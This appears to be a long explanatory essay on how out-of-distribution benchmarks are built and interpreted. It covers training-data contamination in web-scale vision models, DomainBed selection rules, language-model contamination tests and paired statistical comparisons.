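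The models trained on the OOD datasets relied on many of the same shortcuts as the one trained on SQuAD. As with the cows that stand on grass in both countries, a shortcut that also works on the OOD data can raise a model's score there. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because training on TriviaQA produced almost five times as much reliance on shortcuts as training on SQuAD, yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for revealing that reliance. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions distort the rankings. Their study covers only a few models and shortcuts already known to researchers, so the exact values of τ are uncertain, but the gap between 0.81 and 0.09 is large.

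### The case for shifts as they occur

Some benchmark designers avoid changing the relation between inputs and labels. *NICO++* (2023), an image benchmark, presents its low concept shift and high covariate shift as advantages over PACS, DomainNet and others. This makes sense for testing whether a model can recognise familiar classes in new surroundings, because if the relation between inputs and labels also changed, it would be hard to tell which change caused a failure.

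If ordinary training does well on such a benchmark, the benchmark isn't necessarily faulty either. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) observes that in many of the vision tasks used in this field, a single classifier performs well on all domains. Good performance is then possible without information about the test domain, but ordinary training may not find that classifier. On coloured digits, for example, a classifier that used shape would work in every domain, but ordinary training learns to use colour instead.

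Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" should mean. Salaudeen and colleagues associate Wenzel and colleagues with the view that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate out of distribution. They reply that the link between occupation and gender may persist across many datasets because the same bias shaped all of them. A model that uses the link would then look accurate on average but still fail people who don't fit the pattern. This is a good reason to report results for subgroups, but it doesn't make the average wrong as an estimate of overall accuracy.

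If a farm's cameras only record cows on pasture, a model that uses the grass may work well there, and a test with cows in the desert would underestimate its usefulness to the farmer. Like WILDS, a collection made up only of benchmarks without accuracy on the line would not show how often such failures occur. A hospital needs a representative sample of its own patients' X-rays to estimate how accurate a model will be on them. To find out whether the model depends on chest tubes, the hospital also needs a separate score for patients with collapsed lungs and no tube.

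## Which test sets are out of distribution for models trained on the web

Whether a test set is out of distribution depends on the model's training data as well as the test images. ImageNet-R, which includes paintings, toys and embroidery, is out of distribution for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. But a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen many paintings and toys. A high score on ImageNet-R might then reflect what the training data covered, and would be weak evidence that the model can handle kinds of picture it has never seen.

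This argument depends on the factual claims that web collections contain the kinds of image older benchmarks treat as unseen, and that models score well on those benchmarks because they were trained on such images.

### What a web-scale training set contains

LAION-400M is a public collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* estimated how many of them are renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. The team hand-labelled 19,000 images from a version of about 200 million with near-duplicates removed. They counted an image as natural if it kept fine texture, as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it was a collage, a picture of text or a borderline case. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images to sort the rest of the 200 million.

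The estimate depends on how confident a classifier has to be. The strict threshold in the table had 98% precision on validation images, so it gives a conservative, lower estimate.

| Training set | Renditions, strict threshold | Renditions, default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| LAION, 200 million images | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Even by the strict count, LAION has about 16 million renditions, 12 times as many images as the whole ImageNet training set. ImageNet also has roughly 5,000 to 15,000 renditions, so ImageNet-R was never completely out of distribution for the networks it was built to test.

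Blur, noise and compression are also common online. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar images. ImageNet-C's corruptions are therefore not new to a model trained on LAION, though the search doesn't show how common such images are.

### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its own caption get similar numerical representations and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a picture, the model compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a frog", and picks the closest match.

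OpenAI's CLIP models lost about 6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet networks lost 12. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) used effective robustness to examine five possible reasons for the smaller drop.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training set | Earlier studies trained on random subsets | Accuracy changed, effective robustness didn't |
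| Captions during training | Same 463,622 ImageNet pictures, with captions or with class labels | Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend |
| Phrases used at test time | More than 100 experiments with phrases and class names | No more gain than from mixing in random guesses |
| The contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Other contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
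| Training distribution | Models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of captioned Flickr pictures, against ImageNet models | Consistently higher effective robustness |

In the YFCC experiment, a network was trained on the pictures alone, then fine-tuned on the 1.7 million pictures whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Captions still help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on a wide variety of pictures that nobody has sorted into classes.

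The evidence on captions comes from fairly weak models. Models trained from scratch using only the original captions of ImageNet pictures reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears only at larger scale. Fang and colleagues also measured robustness relative to the ImageNet trend, and this comparison favours models trained on other data.

Even if the training distribution explains why a web-trained model does well on drawings, it could do so in two different ways. Varied photographs might teach the model features that also work on drawings, or the training data might contain drawings.

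An earlier study by some of the *Forgotten Domain Generalization* team removed LAION images that closely resembled test images, and found that CLIP trained on the rest still generalised well. Its performance is therefore unlikely to be explained by *sample contamination*, the presence of test images or near-copies in the training data. But the later paper found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million remaining images were renditions. This is *domain contamination*, where the training data contain the kind of image that is supposed to be unseen, even if none of the test images are among them.

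### Training CLIP without the drawings

To measure the effect of domain contamination, *Forgotten Domain Generalization* builds LAION-Natural, a set of about 57 million images that its classifier confidently marked as natural. The paper trains CLIP models from scratch on this set, on a random LAION sample of the same size, and on mixtures of natural images and renditions. It also removes photographs from the rendition test sets and renditions from the natural ones. The table gives average accuracy on the five natural and seven rendition test sets after cleaning.

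| 57 million training images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. Accuracy on natural images rose slightly, and swapping in renditions recovered the lost accuracy, so the drop was not just a result of worse training data. This is strong evidence that more than half of CLIP's accuracy on renditions in this experiment came from having renditions in its training data. The ratio between the two models' accuracies hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images. The team expects the ratio to hold for larger training sets, but this is a conjecture.

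The true effect may be somewhat larger, because LAION-Natural may contain 1 to 3 million images that are not natural. This estimate is based on the classifier's precision, which was 98% on validation images but 95% on a separate test sample. Many of these images are probably ambiguous pictures and not drawings. The effect also looked smaller on the uncleaned test sets. The model trained on LAION-Natural scored 22.0% on their renditions, 4 points higher than on the cleaned sets, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

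Still, 17.8% is far above chance, which is below 1% with this many classes, so the model generalised somewhat from photographs to drawings. Photographs and drawings also complemented each other in training, since models trained on more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A model's score on drawings can therefore depend on both coverage and generalisation, and their effects aren't simply additive.

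The result also doesn't extend to every OOD benchmark. Removing renditions from the training data hardly affected robustness on photographs, so training on renditions can't explain CLIP's advantage on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A.

### Six distortions that are rare online

Removing a kind of image from the training data requires training a new model, so most outside researchers can't use this method to test an existing large model. LAION-C instead uses distortions that are unlikely to be in the training data. It has 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Each of six distortions is applied separately to every photograph at five strengths, which produces about 131,000 images.

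Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on these images, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset. They also took a ViT-Huge trained on LAION and then on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and compares the best model with the best of 19 human observers.

| Distortion | ViT-Huge before | ViT-Huge after | Best model and best person |
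|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace the tiles of the photo | 45.2% | 80.6% | Similar |
| Glitched: strips and colour channels shift sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% | Similar |
| Vertical lines: bent line segments replace the photo | 51.2% | 93.6% | Similar, but people lead at the highest strength |
| Geometric shapes: circles, squares and stars cover the photo | 64.4% | 89.8% | Model far ahead |
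| Stickers: patches of other images cover the photo | 24.6% | 67.4% | Model far ahead |
| Luminance checkerboard: the brightness of neighbouring squares differs sharply | 88.2% | 97.8% | Model far ahead |

Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Models score lower on LAION-C, and its Fréchet inception distance from LAION, which compares the statistics of image features in two datasets, is about 70, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The lower scores are weak evidence because a test can be hard for many reasons. The distance is more direct evidence, though no particular value marks where a dataset becomes out of distribution.

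The fine-tuning experiment, which they ran to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, may be better evidence. If sticker-covered photos had been common in the training data, fine-tuning on more of them should have helped little, but it raised accuracy by 43 points. The model already scored 99.8% on undistorted photos, so the gain didn't come just from learning the 16 classes. Among the six distortions, the evidence is weakest for the checkerboard, because training on it added less than 10 points. Photomosaics and glitch art also exist online, so it is safer to call these distortions rare than absent.

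The 19 observers were university students in a dark room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Each completed 600 trials, for a total of 11,400. If each person's trials were spread evenly over the 30 combinations of distortion and strength, there were only 20 per combination. Picking the best of 19 people on so few trials tends to overstate human ability, while the vision models' scores come from thousands of images. Because this bias favors the humans, the models' lead on three of the distortions is more convincing.

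Many of the models had the advantage of having trained on ImageNet, the source of the photographs, so only the distortions were new to them. The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between their errors ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues suspect that the models use background pixels, among other cues. But the results show that the best models of 2025 matched or beat the best observers at generalising to distortions the models had rarely or never seen.

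### When it matters how a model got its accuracy

A company that sorts clip art needs a model that is accurate on its own pictures, whether the model learned from clip art or generalised from photographs. For that purpose, domain contamination is just good training data. In the LAION-Natural experiment, replacing 13 million photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point.

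The distinction matters when someone uses a score to predict performance on other kinds of images. Suppose two models both score 80% on sketches, but only one had sketches in its training data. They are equally useful for sketches. Now suppose a hospital wants to use one of them on images from a new kind of sensor, which neither has seen. Only the score of the model trained without sketches is evidence that a model can handle at least one unfamiliar kind of image.

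Researchers also need the distinction to explain improvements. If a new training method comes with a new dataset that contains more drawings, either could raise the score on ImageNet-R. A developer who credits the method may then use it on medical images, where the extra drawings don't help. When a model fails, the remedy also depends on the cause, because developers can collect more examples only for shifts they can foresee.

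### Models with undisclosed training data

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million images that it hasn't released, so nobody outside the company can check which test sets are OOD for them. Some researchers still use the labels from when most models were trained on ImageNet. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet as "in-distribution" and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as "out-of-distribution". But without further training, a CLIP model hasn't been trained on ImageNet's labelled training set. All five test sets differ from CLIP's training data in source and procedure, and that data may include pictures like those in any of the five.

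The "out-of-distribution" label affects how readers interpret the scores. In Huang and colleagues' results, one CLIP model scores 66.7% on ImageNet and 74.0% on ImageNet-R, which is supposed to be the harder, unfamiliar test, partly because ImageNet-R has only 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. The average of the four "out-of-distribution" scores is 9.5 points below the ImageNet score, but that gap combines differences in image style, difficulty and number of classes. The paper's main comparison, between methods that adapt CLIP during testing, doesn't depend on the label because every method is tested on the same images.

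Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, try to identify OOD data for vision-language models without access to their training sets. They take images from four public datasets with labeled objects, including COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. Two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, score how well each object's name matches the image. An image-name pair counts as OOD for a model if its score is below 0.05 or if another name scores higher. Pairs that both models flag form the hard group, and pairs that only one flags form the simple group. After a human check and random subsampling, the benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Does this image contain a [class]?" and its negation.

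GPT-4o correctly answered 92.0% of the in-distribution questions, 73.4% of those in the simple group and 65.1% of those in the hard group. The other models' accuracy fell in a similar way, mostly because they missed objects that were there.

The selection rule seems to test difficulty more than distribution. In a street scene with a bus and a pedestrian, both names are correct but only one can score highest, so the ranking rule, taken literally, always flags the other object. This is partly deliberate, since Lin and colleagues define an object as OOD if it is only weakly connected to the main subject of the scene or has an unusual form. A small pedestrian in the background fits that definition, but street photographs with small pedestrians are very common.

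They support their claim with an audit of 50 open models whose training data can be inspected. They applied the same rule to COCO's *training* images and checked whether any text attached to each image in a model's training data mentioned the flagged object. For 49 of the 50 models, they estimate that this happened in at most 5% of cases, even after allowing for sampling error. They infer that the data would be OOD for at least 89% of comparable models.

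The audit shows that the models' training data rarely named those objects in those images. This is a real gap, but the data often included the images themselves and other pictures of the same kinds of object. The 89% also depends on the threshold, because only 27 models pass if the limit is 2%. It also rests on the assumption that the 50 models are independent, although 19 of those listed are versions of one series, InternVL.

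OODBench doesn't establish that its images are OOD for any closed model, such as GPT-4o. The only evidence is that closed models' accuracy falls by about as much as that of open models, and any sufficiently hard set of questions could produce such a fall. Swapping the scoring models for others changed the accuracy of four tested models by no more than 2.2 points, so the benchmark doesn't depend much on the quirks of CLIP or BLIP-2. It is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model notices inconspicuous objects, which matters for driving.

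### New questions for language models

Language models raise the same problem, since published test questions spread quickly online and developers often don't disclose their training text. One response is to write new questions. In 2024, Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Some families of models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little.

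This is another example of dataset replication, so a lower score may only mean that the new problems are slightly harder. With 1,200 problems in each test and an accuracy of 85%, sampling error alone can also produce a gap of almost 3 points. The table compares this design with three others.

| New test | What changes | Other reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | Only the wording | Clumsy or ambiguous phrasing |
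| New numbers | The answer, but not the method | Harder arithmetic |
| Newly written questions | Everything except style and level | Harder or less typical problems |
| A changed rule | The method | Conflict with a rule that is nearly always right |

The first three designs mainly detect sample contamination. A model that has never seen a new school problem has still seen a huge number of similar ones, so the new test is in the same domain as its training data. A small gap on newly written problems is good evidence that memorised answers don't explain the score, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. New questions also stop being new once someone publishes them and developers next collect training text.

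Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how much it helps to have seen the test questions in training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using two methods. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the ones with a correct final answer more likely. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce answers it is given. For each method, they trained one copy of the model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. The table shows results for the larger model, whose supervised training on the training questions used worked solutions.

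| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning: training questions | Reinforcement learning: test questions | Supervised: training questions | Supervised: test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 42.0% | 64.2% |
| HeadQA (health care) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 35.5% | 52.2% |

Training on the test questions brought almost no extra benefit with reinforcement learning, but up to 22 points with supervised training. Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions alone no longer make a benchmark informative about generalisation. The reinforcement learning result can also be read more favourably, because a model that does as well on new questions of the same kind as on those it was trained on has generalised within that distribution, which is what an ID test measures. Either way, the test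 can't measure performance outside the distribution.

The base models may also have seen these benchmarks. Chen and colleagues reply that training raised scores well above the starting point, but a model can improve even if it has already seen some of the answers.

They then trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of 80 problems, ordered by how much their meaning differed from the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the nearest group, but the gain shrank steadily and became a loss of 2.5 points on the furthest. That loss is only two problems out of 80, so it could be chance. The steady decline is more convincing, especially since the smaller model showed it too.

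In another test, they replaced a rule in MATH problems with a false one, for instance by changing the order of arithmetic operations, and marked an answer correct only if it followed the new rule. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% solvable, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the fall. In one example, the model used the standard order of operations instead of the new one. A habit learned from ordinary arithmetic would have the same effect even if the model had not memorised any test answers. These models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, which might follow the changed rule more reliably.

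## Comparing training methods across testbeds

Researchers have proposed many training methods meant to generalise better than empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They compare these methods on testbeds, which are fixed collections of test sets, models and evaluation rules. A higher score is evidence for a method only if the other conditions were the same. Often the network, tuning, pretraining or training data also differs, and any of these can affect the score more than the method does.

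### An equally strong baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested how much the specialised methods gain when every method gets the same treatment. Its testbed, DomainBed, had seven datasets: coloured digits, rotated digits, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita and DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and trained on the others. For each of nine algorithms, including ERM, they tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

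Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) beat the best published results on four datasets. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7%, while the best specialised method had reached 84.5%. They suspect that the improvement came from a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning. These results show that many earlier papers had compared new methods with a weak baseline. ERM isn't necessarily the better method, because, as they point out, the specialised methods might also improve with the same techniques.

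When tested under the same conditions, none of the nine algorithms beat the average of empirical risk minimization (ERM) by more than one point. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that many of these benchmarks leave spurious correlations intact, which may partly explain the result.

Methods should also be compared using the same amount of compute. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) reports that ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, and weight averaging, which merges the networks into one, generally outperform the best specialised methods on these datasets. Both require training multiple networks, and the versions in that paper combine 18 from the hyperparameter search. If a new method also trains 18 networks, it should be compared with an ensemble of 18 ERM networks, because a single ERM network uses much less compute.

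### The rule for choosing a model

Each hyperparameter search produces many networks, and someone has to decide which one to report. In ordinary testing, researchers pick the network with the best score on validation data from the test distribution. In domain generalisation they aren't supposed to have such data. DomainBed therefore implements three selection rules:

- **Training-domain validation** sets aside part of each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on those parts combined.
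- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains with each training domain left out in turn, picks the hyperparameters with the best average on the omitted domains, and retrains on all of them.
- **Test-domain validation**, or "oracle" selection, picks the network with the highest accuracy on labelled examples from the test domain. DomainBed allows 20 such checks per algorithm, all at the end of training.

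The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets and accuracy on the coloured digits alone. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains statistically similar.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | Best other method, average | ERM, coloured digits | IRM, coloured digits |
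|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 58.5% | 70.2% |

On the coloured digits, IRM ties with ERM under the first rule and leads by almost 12 points under the third. When the test domain is the one with the reversed colours, networks that use colour score higher on validation data from the other two domains. IRM can produce better networks, but they can't be identified from the training domains alone.

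The coloured-digits dataset also accounts for IRM's higher average under test-domain validation, 69.2% against 68.9% for ERM. Without it, IRM would be about 1.8 points behind ERM.

Selecting models on the test domain instead of by training-domain validation raises ERM's average by 1.9 points, more than any other method gained over ERM under any of the selection rules. So a paper that selects its own method on the test domain, but copies ERM's score from a table based on training-domain validation, can report a two-point improvement that comes entirely from the difference in selection rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers specify a selection rule for every algorithm and clearly label results selected on the test domain as "oracle" results.

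Papers still differ in the selection rule they use. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports results with test-domain selection in its main text and results with training-domain selection in an appendix. It also tried only five hyperparameter combinations per algorithm instead of 20. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) also uses test-domain selection for its summary of DomainBed results. *Moment Alignment* defends the choice as realistic because few practitioners would deploy a model without first checking it on some data from the new domain. That is a fair point, but someone who has labelled examples from the new domain could also train on them, so the relevant baseline is ERM with those examples added.

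The number of combinations matters most when researchers select by the same score they report. Suppose all combinations are equally good and their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point. The best of five will score about 1.2 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 1.9 points above. A method for which more combinations were tried therefore tends to score higher, even when it is no better than the others.

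Testing each trained model on several domains reduces this effect, because one set of hyperparameters rarely suits all of them by chance. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on three domains in the NICO++ dataset. Compared with validation on the training domains, choosing hyperparameters separately for each test domain raised average accuracy by 1.26 points, and choosing one set for all three raised it by 0.72 points.

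Even without oracle selection, information about the test domain leaks to researchers over time. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation contradictory because researchers repeatedly see scores on the "unseen" domain. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 because of the same concern about reuse.

### Pretraining that already covers the test domain

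Domain contamination can also distort comparisons of training methods, because most networks start from weights pretrained on ImageNet or web images. A method can then score well by preserving what the network learned in pretraining.

Yu and colleagues compared two ways of training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with ERM. One updates only the last layer, so it depends heavily on the pretrained features, while the other updates the whole network and can learn more from the training domains. On Office-Home, accuracy was 67.9% when only the last layer was updated and 65.5% when the whole network was. On the sketches in PACS, which look much less like ImageNet, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%, respectively. So learning more from the training domains often didn't help when the test domain resembled ImageNet.

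That pattern alone doesn't prove the pretraining covered the test domain, because updating a whole network can also damage good general features. But the advantage disappeared when Yu and colleagues used self-supervised pretraining, which learns from images without their labels. With one such method, MoCo-v2, the Office-Home figures were 43.4% for the last layer and 57.3% for the whole network. They recommend this kind of pretraining for comparisons, although the network still learns from ImageNet's images.

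They then ranked ten algorithms again with self-supervised pretraining and, on the larger datasets, two test domains at a time. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third place to eighth with a ResNet-50. RSC, which blocks the features that a network relies on most during training, rose from seventh to second. Pretraining may not explain all of this, since the number of test domains and the size of the search changed too. Fishr's fall is also smaller than it looks, because only 0.7 points separated fifth place from ninth.

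SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of a training run, came first in every ranking and beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points. The 2020 finding that no method clearly beats ERM is therefore out of date, although many specialised methods still score close to ERM.

The gains are larger with web-scale pretraining. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) compared methods that start from a CLIP model trained on 400 million web images. They also split the test images by how closely the untuned model matched each image to the text of its label, and discarded the lowest-scoring images, many of which were mislabeled.

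| Method | All images | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state, beats ERM by 12.6 points. But CLIP without any further training already beats ERM by 6 points, so about half of CLIPood's lead is accuracy that the model lost during ERM training. The model's score before fine-tuning is therefore an essential baseline. Hyperparameter tuning was also unequal, because Teterwak and colleagues used the values that each method's creators recommended.

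Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods exploit pretraining and fail to learn new general features. The low scores on poorly matched images support this only in part. CLIPood gained 9.0 points over the untuned model on those images and 5.7 on the well-matched ones. Some of the larger gain is expected, because the poorly matched group was defined as the images that the untuned model matched weakly, but these figures are not evidence that CLIPood learned nothing new from training. The poorly matched images are also harder in general, as the last row of the table shows.

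Changing the pretraining can reverse even a very consistent result. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) compared an ordinary image network with a version that has quarter-turn rotations built into its design. When both were trained from scratch on nine datasets with three random seeds each, the rotation version led by an average of 10.26 points and won all 27 paired comparisons. After ImageNet pretraining, it was 2.84 points behind the ordinary network. These are mainly in-distribution scores, but a comparison on shifted data could reverse in the same way.

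Freezing most of the network can matter as much. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat the others by at least 2.1 points on average on PACS when training updated only the layers after a frozen network. When training updated the whole network, the method scored 95.0% on the held-out photographs and ERM scored 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS, so this result doesn't rule out an advantage on sketches. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that results on motion-sensor data also depend on the network and the evaluation setting.

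### Leaving out whole datasets

Randomly splitting several pooled datasets puts examples from each dataset in both the training and test data, so the test is in-distribution even if the pool is varied. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this can inflate scores for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, such as attempts to bypass safety rules or hijack an AI agent.

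Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained simple classifiers to detect malicious prompts from the internal activations of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the AUC was 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUC over all held-out prompts was 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between these two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

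In many of these datasets, a classifier can label every prompt correctly by recognising the dataset, without detecting any attack. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. For example, a classifier that recognises the format of a corporate email archive can label every prompt in it "harmless". A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But single-class datasets can't fully explain the gap, because there was also a 12.5-point gap on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

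The overall figure doesn't show how much results vary between datasets. Fomin also compared accuracy on the official test splits of six datasets with accuracy when each dataset was left out entirely. The gap was 1.2 points for one dataset and 25.4 for another.

Shortcuts explain only part of the gap. Leaving out a dataset may also remove the only training examples of a particular attack. The 0.912 figure also pools scores from classifiers trained on different data. If one of them generally gives higher scores, the pooled AUC falls even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The 0.912 figure is still a better guide than 0.996 for a developer whose users will write prompts unlike those in any of the datasets.

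Holding out a dataset tests out-of-distribution performance only if the training data contains no closely related dataset. The two datasets that Fomin merged used identical instructions for the same password game, so holding out only one would have given the classifier an unfair advantage.

### What the average hides on CIFAR-10-W

An average over domains can favour a method that does badly on the domains that matter. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) warns against relying on averages alone, but notes that four or six domains are too few to compare performance on the worst ones. CIFAR-10-W has 180 test sets, made with search engines and an image generator, so it allows a closer look at the worst domains.

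Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on one to four extra sets, called sources, and tested it on all 180. With one source, ERM averaged 72.27%. With four, it averaged 87.85%, and the best method, spectral decoupling (SD), averaged 89.01%. SD penalises large outputs to discourage a network from relying on a few dominant features. Going from one source to four added 15.58 points for ERM, while switching from ERM to SD with four sources added 1.16. Five of the ten alternatives to ERM that they tested with four sources scored below it.

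Going from one source to four also raised the number of images from 4,000 to 16,901. In what they call a rough experiment, Sun and colleagues found that one source with a similar number of images could help about as much as several. The validation data also changed, because they came from the same sources.

The single source contains generated photographs. The other three contain generated cartoons, photographs from the search engine Yandex, and cartoons from Yandex. Cartoons make up two of the four sources and 60 of the 180 test sets. The table groups the published results by type of test set, counting each set equally.

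| Test sets | Number | ERM, one source | ERM, four sources | SD minus ERM, one source | SD minus ERM, four sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated photographs | 12 | 95.39% | 98.77% | −1.89 | +0.08 |
| Searched photographs | 95 | 81.77% | 91.63% | +0.74 | +1.06 |
| Generated unusual scenes | 13 | 79.79% | 87.49% | +1.15 | +0.78 |
| Generated cartoons | 12 | 77.00% | 95.89% | +0.49 | +0.67 |
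| Searched cartoons | 48 | 44.48% | 75.72% | +0.19 | +1.85 |
| All | 180 | 72.27% | 87.85% | +0.43 | +1.16 |

The cartoon sets make up a third of the collection but account for about 62% of ERM's gain from the extra sources. Accuracy on searched cartoons rose by 31 points. This is mostly evidence that training on cartoons helps with cartoons, because the model had already seen that style.

The intermediate results fit this explanation, because each added source helped most with its own kind of picture. Sun and colleagues don't name the second source they added, but it was probably the generated cartoons, since it raised ERM's accuracy on searched cartoons by 12 points and lowered it on searched photographs by 1. The third source, which was photographic, raised accuracy on searched photographs by 10 points. The fourth raised accuracy on searched cartoons by 13 points and on searched photographs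 by only 1.

When trained on one source, SD had the highest average but was 1.89 points worse than ERM on the generated photographs, the test sets most like its training data. Someone who chose a method by its average would pick the wrong one for classifying such pictures.

Sun and colleagues' table only partly supports their summary that domain-generalisation methods consistently beat the baseline on near-OOD sets and become less effective on far-OOD sets. With one source, SD helped more on searched photographs than on searched cartoons, but it did worse than the baseline on the nearest sets. With four sources, its largest gain in points was on searched cartoons. In their appendix, SagNet, a method meant to reduce reliance on style, scored 0.56 points above ERM on searched cartoons with three sources and 0.59 points below it on searched photographs.

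The choice of measure also matters. With four sources, SD helped more on searched photographs than on searched cartoons when measured by the share of ERM's errors it removed (about 13% against 8%). "Near" and "far" depend on the training data, so searched cartoons are not equally far for a network trained only on photographs and one trained partly on cartoons.

### Paired tests and repeated runs

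Two models tested on the same images should be compared image by image. Suppose models A and B both classify a test set of 2,000 images, about the size of CIFAR-10.1, and each has an accuracy near 90%. On 1,880 images, both are right or both are wrong. Of the other 120, only A is right on 72 and only B is right on 48. A leads by 24 images, or 1.2 percentage points.

An unpaired test treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples of images. It divides the gap by its standard error:

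z = 0.012 / √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 1.26.

McNemar's test uses only the images on which one model is right and the other wrong:

z = (72 − 48) / √(72 + 48) ≈ 2.19.

If the models were equally accurate, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur about 5% of the time. So the paired test gives reasonable evidence that A is better on this kind of image, and the unpaired test doesn't. The paired test is more sensitive because the models tend to fail on the same hard images, and those shared failures don't show which model is better. If their errors were independent, the models would differ on about 360 images, and the same 24-image lead would give a paired z of 1.26, the same as the unpaired z.

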